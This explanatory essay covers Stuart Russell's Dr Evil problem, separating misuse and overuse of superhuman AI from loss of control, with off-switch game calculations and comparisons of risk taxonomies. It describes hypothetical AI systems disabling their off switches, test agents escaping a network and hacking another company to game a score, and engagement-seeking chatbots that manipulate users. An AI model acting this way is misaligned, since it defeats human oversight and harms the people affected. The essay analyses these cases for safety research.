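# Misuse and overuse of superhuman AI, and the Dr Evil problem

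## Where the distinction comes from

Stuart Russell describes misuse and overuse as two of the three ways superhuman AI could go badly wrong. Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms people at most or all tasks that need thought, including planning in the real world. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. He described all three dangers in a 2018 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Stuart Russell*, and returned to them in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on how people might keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

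Most of that book is about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends its operators did not intend and they cannot stop or correct it. Misuse is the intentional use of AI to cause harm. Overuse is delegating so much to AI, without harmful intent, that people lose abilities or authority they need or value. Russell thinks loss of control has a technical solution, at least in principle. Misuse and overuse would remain problems even with that solution. Someone with harmful aims could decline to use the safe design, which is the Dr Evil problem. Well-meaning people could rely on safe machines so much that they could no longer run their own civilisation, which is called enfeeblement.

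The passages on Dr Evil and on overuse fill fewer than four pages at the end of the book. They matter because they describe the problems that remain even if a reader accepts the rest of Russell's argument. To understand why these problems remain, a reader needs to know something about his solution.

### The standard model and Russell's alternative

Russell calls the way engineers have nearly always built AI the standard model. People write down a fixed objective, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. A route-finder minimises the cost of getting to a destination. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximises a numerical reward. Russell (2022) adds in *If We Succeed*, an essay in *Daedalus*, that control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise losses and economists maximise utilities in much the same way.

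This goes well when the objective is complete, as it is in chess. Outside games, people leave things out of the objective, and a capable machine has no reason to spare what they omit or to accept correction. Suppose a robot's sole objective is to fetch the coffee. It does better by disabling its own off switch because, as Russell puts it, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. This incentive follows from the objective and doesn't require a survival instinct. Adding a rule against disabling the switch doesn't help much. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a robot that obeys such a rule to the letter by surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares writing these prohibitions to writing tax law, which governments have been failing to get right for thousands of years.

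The proposed replacement is provably beneficial AI, in which the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out unsure what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. If a person reaches for the off switch, the machine can infer that it was probably about to do something the person would not like.

The word "provably" refers to theorems about a mathematical model of a machine and a person, and Russell warned in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that such a model may fail to match the real world in some crucial way. His book gives a small example of how that might happen. A robot assumes from the outset that its owner values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but her true figure is 12 cents. As evidence comes in, the robot becomes certain that the answer is 25 cents, so it stops asking. Russell's remedy is never to rule out a possible preference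 in advance, which he concedes is hard in practice. The design is therefore a research programme with some good theorems, and it is not yet ready to use. The problems of misuse and overuse concern what would follow if it worked.

### An off-switch calculation

The clearest of those theorems comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote. The paper describes a game between a human and a robot in which the robot moves first. It can act without asking. It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is trying to maximise value for the human, but it does not know how much the action is worth to her.

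For example, suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off gives 0. If the robot waits, and the human knows which kind of action it is, she allows it if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Waiting therefore has the highest expected value, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The last row of the table changes only the human.

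| What the robot does | Action is good (probability 0.6) | Action is bad (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a human who knows which it is | +10 | 0 | +6 |
| Waits for a human who approves everything | +10 | −20 | −2 |

In general, when the human always chooses correctly, the robot's gain from waiting over its next-best option is the smaller of the expected good she lets through (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected harm she blocks (0.4 × 20 = 8). Both are positive as long as the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. If the robot is certain, as in the standard model, one of them is zero and it gains nothing by waiting.

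In the example above, a robot with nobody to ask would have switched itself off. Russell's book gives an example in which the robot would act instead. A robot assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its owner, and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth +10 on average, so the robot would go ahead if it couldn't ask her. But there is a 60 per cent chance that she will like the plan, and its average value is +30 if she does, so asking first is worth +18 on average. Even a robot with good reason to be confident therefore does better by letting its owner switch it off.

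Waiting helps the robot only if the human knows something about the action's value. If the human approves every request without looking, waiting is worth exactly as much as acting without asking, and if the human decides by tossing a coin, it is worth −1. In either case this robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state more generally that waiting never beats the better of the other two options if the human's choice has no connection with the value of the action.

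*The Off-Switch Game* doesn't require a flawless human. In one version, the person errs mostly when little is at stake, and the robot defers less as her errors grow and as its own uncertainty shrinks. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult, which should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curves and error formulas that the original assumed for convenience. It shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics, for any pattern of belief and any pattern of human irrationality. This makes the result mathematically more robust, but the analysis still takes the human's wishes and competence as given.

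### What the design takes for granted

One assumption is that the builder adopts this design. The theorem describes the incentives of a robot that somebody has already chosen to make uncertain and deferential, not those of a person who would prefer to build something else. Russell calls this the issue of adoption in the *Daedalus* essay. He is fairly hopeful that researchers and governments could agree on design standards, since early failures would damage whole industries and not only the firm at fault. He is "less sanguine" about enforcement, citing the poor record against malware.

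A builder might also pass over the design without malice. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reported Russell's warning that the contest between technology companies could risk human extinction, which their executives are not trying to cause. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said that companies working towards superintelligence should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people, though he added that "safe" is hard to define precisely for AI. Such a rule could bind a company that answers to a regulator, but it would do much less to restrain the person the Dr Evil problem is about, who hides from regulators.

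The design also assumes that the human in charge wants good things and keeps exercising judgement. The first assumption matters because every figure in the table measures value to the human who holds the switch. If he is a poisoner, +10 means a successful poisoning, and a robot that defers to him perfectly will help him poison people. Russell's full proposal is less naive than the two-player game because it considers the preferences of people in general, including the victims. But Russell lists as an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect many people, and he names the preferences of evil individuals as one of the issues.

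The last row of the table shows what happens when judgement fails. Nobody intends any harm, but the safeguard gives no protection. That row understates the worry about overuse, because the game ends after one decision and treats the human's ability to tell good actions from bad as fixed. The worry is that this ability will wear away over years or generations, because the machine is usually right and learning to check it is hard work. The game also leaves out a second worry, that people might lose skills and authority they value for their own sake, even if every decision the machine took for them was a good one.

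### Dr Evil and a shifting vocabulary

The Dr Evil problem is named after the villain of the *Austin Powers* comedies, which began in 1997. Mike Myers plays him as a parody of James Bond villains, above all Ernst Stavro Blofeld, and he schemes to terrorise the world or take it over. The name is handy but slightly misleading, since it suggests a lone mastermind, while Russell's list is of criminals, terrorists and rogue nations. Adam Elga's *Defeating dr. evil with self-locating belief* (2004), a philosophical puzzle about how seriously Dr Evil should take the idea that he is his own duplicate, is unrelated.

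About an hour and a quarter into his 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell described loss of control as a failure mode that researchers can address. Even if they succeed, he said, Dr Evil would have no reason to use the safe systems and would make unsafe ones, which would then get out of control. Russell called this partly a policing problem and partly a cultural problem for his own profession, in how it teaches people which kinds of system are safe. He introduced overuse as the "third major failure mode" and nicknamed it the WALL-E problem, after the animated film. He said that overuse is not a technical problem and that AI can't solve it.

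In 2018 Dr Evil was a character in an example. By 2019 the name had become a label for a problem. In *Interview with Stuart Russell*, published that year on the Psychology of Technology website, the interviewer asks Russell to explain "what you've called the 'Dr. Evil' problem".

Chapter 10 of *Human Compatible*, published the same year, is titled "Problem Solved?". Its section on "Misuse" places Dr Evil in a secret underground bunker, where he finds regulation intolerable. As in the 2018 version, Russell worries less that the evil schemes would succeed than that they would fail because the schemers would lose control of badly designed machines. In this account, misuse matters mainly because it can lead to loss of control. The ordinary meaning of the word is wider and includes schemes that succeed, such as a poisoning that goes to plan. Russell uses this wider meaning elsewhere, including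 in an earlier chapter titled "Misuses of AI". Overuse comes up later in Chapter 10, when an imagined philosopher objects that suitably designed machines would never permit the "overuse of automation". Russell agrees about the machines but worries that people may not listen to them.

The bluntest version of the distinction is in Russell's 2020 lecture slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*. On the summary slide, he calls provably beneficial AI "possible and desirable", and in the last line he calls the problems of misuse and overuse "completely unsolved". The slide gives no argument for this. Russell called the problems unsolved even though he had suggested remedies for both in the book a year earlier, because none of those remedies had the standing of the off-switch theorem.

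Russell's use of "misuse" later becomes inconsistent. In his 2022 *Daedalus* essay, he first applies "misuses" to things that people already do with AI, such as cybercrime, surveillance and disinformation. He then discusses Dr Evil, who removes the safeguards from a safe design. In the next paragraph he writes that the problem of misuse "is not limited to evil masterminds" and describes enfeeblement, in which people grow weaker as machines take over the management of their civilisation. Enfeeblement, which had been a separate failure mode in 2018, comes under misuse in this essay.

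The three-way division of 2018 is more useful than that grouping because it separates misuse from overuse, which call for different responses. Dr Evil knows he is causing harm and will try to evade whoever tries to stop him, so it makes sense for Russell to propose policing. Police can do little about a whole population that has lost the habit of learning how things work, and for that problem Russell calls in *Human Compatible* for a cultural movement. The grouping does have some basis, since in both cases a safe design is available and people choose to depart from it. Dr Evil discards it, and everyone else asks for machines a little more helpful than they would otherwise be.

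## What counts as misuse, what counts as overuse, and what is neither

People have to decide which problem a real case presents before they can choose between policing and a cultural movement. Russell uses the word "misuse" too loosely to help much with that. Other researchers have defined it more carefully, but one of their definitions, from Google DeepMind, doesn't cover Dr Evil.

### Two definitions of misuse

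*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that at least matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It defines misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, "against the intent of the developer". Using the system can mean asking it for something, modifying it or deploying it. The definition therefore covers both a malicious user, who might trick a company's chatbot into helping with a cyberattack, and a malicious modifier, who gets hold of a model and trains it to stop refusing.

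Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse more simply, as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Their definition doesn't mention the developer, and it leaves out accidents and incompetent use because nobody intends the harm in those cases.

The two definitions give different answers when the user is also the developer. Suppose Dr Evil trains a model in his bunker and uses it to shut down a country's hospitals. This is misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition but not under Shah and colleagues', because the developer intended the harm. It doesn't fit the other three areas of risk in Shah and colleagues' paper either. Misalignment covers harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's wishes. Mistakes are harms that the developer didn't want and the system didn't know it would cause. Structural risks are harms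 that no person or AI system intends. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas don't cover everything. If the machine escapes Dr Evil's control, which Russell worries about more, the result counts as misalignment because the machine has acted against its developer's wishes.

The clause about the developer is there for a practical reason. Shah and colleagues write as a developer, and they group risks by which remedies work against them. Their remedies for misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting access to vetted customers and protecting the model's parameters from theft. These only work if the developer wants to prevent harm. A company planning its own safeguards can reasonably ignore the case where the company is the villain, but the Dr Evil problem is about that case.

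Shah and colleagues say their definition is similar to the one Brundage and colleagues proposed for "malicious use" in 2018. The older definition is wider in that it covers any individual or organisation that deploys AI to undermine someone else's security, whoever built the system, so it includes Dr Evil.

All these definitions depend on intention. A ransomware gang that locks a hospital's files intends the harm because that is how it gets paid, even if it would be just as happy to get the money some other way. Someone who merely tolerates harm does not intend it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of AI risks to society, describes a fictional firm, X-corp, whose automated testing system discovers that it can win users by getting existing users to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, an outside audit finds nothing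 conclusive, and the company carries on. *TASRA* calls this wilful indifference and distinguishes it from deliberate weaponisation. But if X-corp's executives understood how the system was winning users and kept it running for that reason, they would be using the harm to win users, and this would be misuse.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. Anderljung and Hazell call misuse a contentious and political concept, and limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would recognise as misuse. With that caveat, for the purposes of Russell's argument, misuse is any use of AI by someone who intends harm, as an end or as a means, whether or not they built the system.

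### Three conditions for overuse

Neither Shah and colleagues nor Anderljung and Hazell define overuse. Russell's account implies three conditions: nobody has a harmful aim, the system does what people ask, and the harm comes from how much they delegate or what they delegate.

Imagine a hospital that buys software to read X-rays. The software does this better than the radiologists did, so the hospital stops training radiologists, and twenty years later nobody on the staff can read an X-ray. This meets all three conditions. Small changes to the story would turn it into something else:

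- If the supplier had planned all along to make the hospital dependent and then blackmail it, this would be misuse.
- If the software missed fractures, it would be malfunctioning. A radiologist who approved its reports without looking would be guilty of overreliance, which in a single case is a user error.
- If the software secretly altered records so that the hospital would not replace it, and the staff could not stop it, this would be loss of control.

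Without the second condition, nearly every AI failure would count as overuse, since a machine that nobody used would do no damage. The third condition is harder to apply, but one useful test is to ask whether better software would fix the problem. Better software would catch the fractures, but it wouldn't help the hospital whose staff have forgotten how to read X-rays, and it might make matters worse by giving the hospital even less reason to train anyone.

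The X-ray case is about the amount of delegation, but the kind can matter by itself. A judge who lets software decide only a few sentences a year keeps all her skills, and the sentences may all be fair, but she has given away an authority that many people want a human to hold.

Losing a skill is not always a harm. Few people today can shoe a horse, for example, and hardly anyone minds. AI is overused only when people lose something they need or value, so the definition of overuse, like that of misuse, contains a value judgement.

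Overuse is harder to separate from structural harm, which arises from competition or incentives without any single actor intending it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents overlooked this kind of harm. One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped cause the war, although historians still dispute this. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider a risk structural if it would stay about the same even if one person or organisation behaved differently.

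By that test, overuse and structural harm overlap, but either can occur without the other. A student who never learns to write because a chatbot writes all his essays is overusing AI under little structural pressure, since he could solve the problem by stopping. A firm that automates its management because its rivals have done so may be a case of both, since it might go bankrupt if it stopped. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also give an example of structural harm without overuse. If AI helped one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its power to retaliate and might therefore escalate first in a crisis, even if neither country delegated any decision to a machine.

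Gradual disempowerment is also near the border. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as humanity slowly losing control over large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. This need not be loss of control in Russell's sense, because each machine might do its own job properly while people's influence over the whole shrinks. If so, gradual disempowerment is overuse on a civilisational scale, probably encouraged by competition.

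### The older meaning of "misuse"

Readers who know aviation or industrial safety may find this vocabulary confusing, because researchers in those fields have long used "misuse" for something close to overuse. In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four terms:

- **Use** is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- **Misuse** is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions.
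- **Disuse** is neglecting automation or using it too little.
- **Abuse** is what designers and managers do when they automate tasks without proper regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's job then tends to consist of whatever the machine leaves over.

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes misuse and disuse to bad choices between using automation and doing a task by hand. For example, an operator may not realise he has a choice, or may misjudge how useful each option is. Misuse in this literature does not require any intent to harm. A pilot who trusts the autopilot for too long misuses it in Parasuraman and Riley's sense but not in Anderljung and Hazell's.

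The human-factors term doesn't quite match overuse either. The nearest equivalent to overuse is overreliance, which does most of its damage when a machine goes wrong and nobody is checking, whereas overuse can do damage even if the machine never goes wrong. Parasuraman and Riley's "abuse", which they note can push operators into both misuse and disuse, is closer in one way because it concerns what institutions hand over to machines.

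People can also delegate too little, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse. They say that its common cause is false alarms, which often arise because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose that an engine fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and that an alarm catches every fault but also goes off on 1 per cent of flights without a fault. Over 1,000 flights, about ten of its roughly eleven alarms will be false. Pilots may well learn to ignore the alarm, even when an engine is failing.

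### Where overuse appears in five classifications

In well-known classifications of AI risk, overuse appears under several headings or not at all. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database built at MIT that by 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications and other documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. The table compares both with the three schemes already mentioned.

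| Classification | How it divides risks | Place of misuse | Place of overuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accidents and structure | Misuse, which includes any unethical use | No mention, but structure fits when competition drives it |
| Critch and Russell | Six types, mostly by what the AI's creators expected and intended | Types 5 and 6: weaponisation by criminals and by states | No type of its own, but related stories in types 1 to 3 |
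| Slattery and colleagues | Seven domains of harm | Domain 4: malicious actors and misuse | Domain 5: overreliance, and loss of human agency |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks | Misuse, unless the developer intends the harm | Examples among the structural risks |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks | Malicious use | Systemic risks, under human autonomy |

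Critch and Russell's scheme is the most surprising of these, because it has no place for overuse, one of Russell's own three dangers. It takes the form of a decision tree. If no unified group is accountable for creating the AI, the risk is type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Otherwise, the type depends on the creators. If they didn't expect a major impact, the risk is type 2, and if they expected an impact but no substantial danger, it is type 3. If they foresaw the danger but didn't intend harm, it is type 4, wilful indifference. If they intended harm, it is type 5 if they are criminals and type 6 if they act for a state. Dr Evil therefore has a place on this tree, unlike in Shah and colleagues' scheme. Overuse has none because it depends on what users do, and the tree classifies risks by the AI's creators.

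Dependence comes up in Critch and Russell's stories, but in none of them do machines do everything people ask and people grow feeble as a result. In one story, governments use an AI mediator to negotiate their treaties. It settles short-term disputes but makes the agreements more and more complicated, until the governments depend on it to run their foreign affairs. Over time, trade declines and wars become more common. This fails the second condition for overuse, because the mediator learned to maximise engagement, which isn't what the governments wanted from it. In another story, more than half of people in their twenties regularly take advice from the same chatbot. It often tells them to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress, and groups of friends leave their jobs or colleges together. Here the harm does come from the amount of use, but people lose work and education, not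 the ability to make their own decisions.

Slattery and colleagues come closest to giving overuse its own category. Their subdomain on loss of human agency includes people who delegate key decisions to AI and may end up "cognitively enfeebled", which is almost Russell's own word. They put excessive trust and emotional dependence in a neighbouring subdomain. They also code each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. These codes can't distinguish overuse from a careless typing error, since both would be unintentional harms that humans cause after deployment. Slattery and colleagues also haven't tested whether independent readers would sort new risks in the same way. The average classification in their collection covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so it isn't unusual for one to leave out a whole kind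 of risk.

Shah and colleagues' examples of structural risks include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, and AI systems that gradually take over political and economic responsibilities. They leave these risks out of scope because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone. They define structural risks as harms that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented. This definition fits the companion example less well, because a person who spends too much time with an AI companion could, in principle, spend less.

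The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts loss of control under malfunctions and human autonomy under systemic risks. This division is helpful for Russell's argument because it allows for people losing their autonomy to machines that work perfectly well.

### Four hard cases

Some governments use AI to watch their own populations, and their laws permit it. Anderljung and Hazell count repressive surveillance by authoritarian governments as misuse, and cite China's persecution of the Uyghurs, which a UN report said might constitute crimes against humanity. Such surveillance meets their definition even when domestic law allows it, and it should, since a government that wants to persecute people can usually pass a law allowing it. Who built the system matters more. If a ministry uses a general-purpose model against its developer's wishes, Shah and colleagues also count this as misuse. If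 the ministry builds its own model, or a contractor builds one for this purpose, their definition no longer applies, and the ministry is in the same position as Dr Evil.

A government's intentions are often open to argument. Officials will say they want to catch criminals. If the surveillance works by frightening the government's opponents into silence, it is misuse, because the harm is a means to an end. If the cameras catch burglars, and officials know and accept that they also spread fear as a side effect, the case is closer to X-corp's wilful indifference.

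A second case is a general staff that lets AI choose targets. An army at war intends to harm its enemies, so on a literal reading of Anderljung and Hazell's definition, any use of AI in combat would be misuse. Most people would reserve the word for wrongful attacks, such as the deliberate killing of civilians, and the ethics and law of war have to determine which attacks are wrongful. Even if every attack is lawful and every target correct, letting AI choose targets would be overuse if officers lost the ability to judge targets for themselves, or handed over a decision that people want a human commander to make. The first condition for overuse, that nobody has a harmful aim, has to mean here that nobody aims at this particular loss, because the officers do aim at some harm.

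The same case can involve two further problems. If the system mistakes a school for a barracks, that is a malfunction, and Shah and colleagues name military applications as one of the few settings where an AI system's mistakes could plausibly cause severe harm. If the generals would rather keep the decision but hand it over because they fear a faster enemy, the problem is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, then a prominent voice in American defence policy, as saying that the United States would probably do this only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage. A single weapons programme can therefore have several labels, depending on which harm one is asking about.

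The third case is a lonely man who talks to a chatbot for hours every day. Depending on something is not in itself a harm, and he may be better off than he was before. It becomes overuse if the chatbot gives him the company he asks for but he loses friendships, or an ability to make friends, that he needs or would want to keep. A worse possibility is the "racketeering" that Critch and Russell warn of, in which a system that gains from its user's engagement learns to create problems that make him rely on it more. A chatbot that kept its user lonely in this way would be failing to do what he asked, even if he never noticed. If the company knew and did nothing, this would be wilful indifference, and if the company designed the chatbot to do it, this would be misuse. All these cases could look the same from the outside.

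In the fourth case, a careless operator gives an AI agent access to her company's files, tells it to tidy up and approves its plan without reading it. The agent deletes the customer records. Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse excludes this because she intended no harm. If the agent had no way of knowing that the records mattered, Shah and colleagues would call the deletion a mistake. It isn't overuse either, because the agent got the job wrong and reading the plan carefully would have prevented the damage. The best word for it is negligence, which most of these schemes leave out.

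In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk on the forum LessWrong, one reader placed negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that calling something an accident needn't excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give another example of a blameworthy accident, Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

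### An attack that nobody ordered

The hardest case to label is an attack that nobody told the AI to carry out. Suppose a developer tests the hacking abilities of several hundred AI agents on a network it believes is isolated. The agents find a way out and break into another company's servers to look for clues to how the test is scored.

This wouldn't be misuse under either definition because there is no malicious user, even though the other company has suffered the kind of attack people usually call misuse. It wouldn't be overuse either, because the agents went beyond their task and so the second condition isn't met. This holds even though the developer delegated a lot and might have prevented the attack by using fewer agents or watching them more closely.

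Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the break-in would probably be misalignment. The definition requires that the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, but they use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover any behaviour whose cause lies in the system or its training rather than in an outside circumstance the system couldn't have known about. A habit of looking for any way to raise the score, learned in training, would be such a cause.

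The attack would also be a loss of control if the developer could not stop the agents. If the developer notices the attack after a few days and shuts them down, the loss of control is at most temporary, unlike the permanent kind that Russell fears. If the agents worked together, the case would also fall under Slattery and colleagues' subdomain for risks that arise when AI systems interact. Only 7 per cent of the classifications they collected mention such risks.

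If a criminal had used the same agents to attack the same company, the damage might have been identical. But that would have been misuse, and investigators would have looked for the criminal as well as for the gap in the developer's network.

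## The Dr Evil argument, step by step

Suppose that the developer in the last example closed the gap in its network, and that developers everywhere learned to build superhuman AI that stays under control. Russell's argument is that the criminal would still be dangerous. Russell never sets it out formally, but it needs five premises:

1. A safe design for superhuman AI exists.
2. At least one person with harmful aims has no use for it, either because it would frustrate his plans or because he doesn't care about safety.
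3. He can build or obtain a powerful system without the safeguards.
4. Nothing reliably stops him.
5. The system may escape his control too.

The claim that a safe design exists is a concession for the sake of argument. If no safe design exists, Dr Evil is still dangerous, but so is everyone else who builds superhuman AI. If he gets his unsafe system and nobody stops him, he might do great harm on purpose, and if the system can escape his control, he might also cause harm he never intended, including to himself.

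The conclusion is only that this might happen. That is enough for Russell to show that a technical solution wouldn't end the danger, but a government couldn't use the argument to decide how much to spend on prevention.

Russell gives little evidence that Dr Evil could get a powerful system or that nobody would stop him. His main support is a comparison with malware in the *Daedalus* essay, which calls Dr Evil a "hugely magnified version" of that problem. The comparison supports his case only partly, since malware does damage every day and civilisation has survived it. For his argument to work, there would have to be a kind of malware so destructive that one success would be too many. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he said it would take "a huge set of assumptions" to suppose that researchers will rebuild AI from scratch, that governments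 will regulate it and that somebody will police the rules. This is a good reason not to take enforcement for granted, though it doesn't show that enforcement would fail.

### A villain who destroys the world by accident

Russell's Dr Evil wants to rule the world but ends it by mistake, because he has built his machine on the standard model and given it a fixed, incomplete objective. Suppose he tells it to make him the most powerful person on Earth for the rest of his life. The machine could do this by killing everybody else. If he adds that he wants subjects, it could keep a few thousand people sedated.

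Dr Evil could keep adding conditions, but Russell thinks this is hopeless. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast debate *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he said that an objective with a thousand terms would probably still lack a million others. For instance, nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things people care about, because nobody is thinking of changing it, but many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimiser will typically push whatever the list omits to an extreme if that helps with what the list includes. Dr Evil cares about fewer things than most people do, but he presumably still needs things he might forget to list, such as breathable air.

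Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, was Russell's opponent in that debate. He made two objections to fears about superhuman AI in general, and both are weaker against the Dr Evil argument. One is that people confuse intelligence with dominance. Humans have both because they evolved by competing with one another, but a designed machine has no reason to want power. Pinker may be right about machines, but in the Dr Evil argument the man giving the machine its orders is the one who wants power. Pinker's premise that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals even helps the argument, because a very capable machine could then have Dr Evil's goals.

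Pinker also objects that nobody would be stupid enough to give a machine control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it. Russell replied that testing is less reliable than Pinker supposes. Intel tested its Pentium chip extensively and still missed a fault that caused errors in some divisions. Testing a machine that acts on the whole world is much harder, since the tester would have to simulate the world and all the ways the machine could use it. Dr Evil is in a worse position than Intel because he can't rehearse his takeover in public or bring in outside auditors.

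In the same debate, Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either make the technology safe or restrict it severely. That reason for optimism about the industry doesn't apply to Dr Evil, who is the person least likely to obey the restrictions.

### Loyal machines and beneficial machines

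Dr Evil may have a use for a safe machine, even though it seems obvious that he wouldn't. A would-be world ruler ought to want a machine that understands his wishes, asks when it is unsure and lets him switch it off. Whether he can have one depends on whether "safe" means loyal to the owner or good for everyone.

If Dr Evil is the only human in the off-switch game, a deferential robot serves his malicious aims, so he has no reason to look for another design.

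Russell, however, wants the machine to take account of Dr Evil's victims too. He wrote in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (*Scientific American*, 2016) that some people are "just plain evil and should be neither helped nor emulated". A machine that learns human values by watching people must therefore meet two separate requirements: it must not adopt a poisoner's values, and it must refuse to fetch his poison even though it has correctly inferred that he wants it.

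Even if the AI counts everyone's preferences, it will not always refuse. In the table below, a takeover is worth +100 to Dr Evil and −1 to each of 1,000 other people. An act of cruelty is worth +10 to a sadist, purely because he enjoys his victim's pain, and −5 to the victim.

| What the machine counts | Value of the takeover | Value of the cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| Only its owner's preferences | +100 | +10 |
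| Everyone's preferences, added up | −900 | +5 |
| Everyone's preferences, except pleasure in other people's suffering | −900 | −5 |

A loyal machine helps with both. A machine that adds up everyone's preferences refuses the takeover but helps the sadist, because he enjoys the cruelty more than his victim minds it. To stop this, someone has to decide that malicious preferences don't count. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Russell cites on this problem in the *Daedalus* essay, argued for excluding them in a 1977 article, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior*. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought our duty to satisfy other people's preferences rests on goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another, so Harsanyi left sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum.

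Harsanyi's rule requires the machine to know why people want things. A shopkeeper who cuts her prices to win customers may behave for months just like one who cuts them to ruin a man she hates. Envy is even harder to deal with because many ordinary wishes contain some of it. If a man enjoys his large house partly because his neighbour's is smaller, a machine following Harsanyi would have to count some of his pleasure and ignore the rest. Russell lists such relative preferences as a separate problem from the preferences of evil people.

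The machine doesn't need Harsanyi's rule to refuse to help with the takeover. Dr Evil may want power for ordinary reasons, such as money and safety from his enemies, and the machine can count all of them and still refuse because the losses to everyone else are greater. The rule matters for the rarer villain whose pleasure in hurting people outweighs their pain, or for a large crowd who each enjoy one victim's suffering a little.

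Even if researchers knew how to build the beneficial machine, customers might prefer the loyal one. Robert Wiblin describes the dilemma in a summary of *Human Compatible* that introduces his 80,000 Hours interview with Russell. If everyone has a machine that serves only its owner, people who care less about others do better, because their machines won't hold back for other people's sake as a considerate owner's would. Laws against antisocial behaviour may not fix this, since a superintelligent machine could find ways to jump every queue without breaking any rule. If machines serve everyone equally, they will go to Somalia, where people need more help, and few customers will pay for a robot that leaves. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to make their machines at least somewhat loyal to their owners.

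If shops sell loyal machines, Dr Evil will probably use one. The premise that he has no use for the safe design is then false, but nobody else is better off, because his scheme is more likely to work. If every machine on sale is beneficial, he has to alter one or build his own. He may be tempted to change only whose preferences the machine serves, leaving its uncertainty and deference intact. If that works, he has a loyal machine. If he makes a mistake, or builds on the standard model because he knows no better, he may lose control of the machine.

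Russell concentrates on the case where Dr Evil loses control of his machine, which assumes that he is a bad or hasty engineer. That may often be true of people who work in secret without colleagues to check their work, but Russell doesn't show that it must be. The argument is stronger without this assumption, because a villain is dangerous whether or not he keeps control of his machine, and a safe design that other people use doesn't by itself stop him.

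### Why the number of villains matters

Only one Dr Evil has to succeed for the argument to hold, so the danger can be large even if each candidate is very unlikely to succeed. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out that humanity is made up of billions of people, along with countries and companies that have their own aims, so it can't decide to be careful the way a single mind could.

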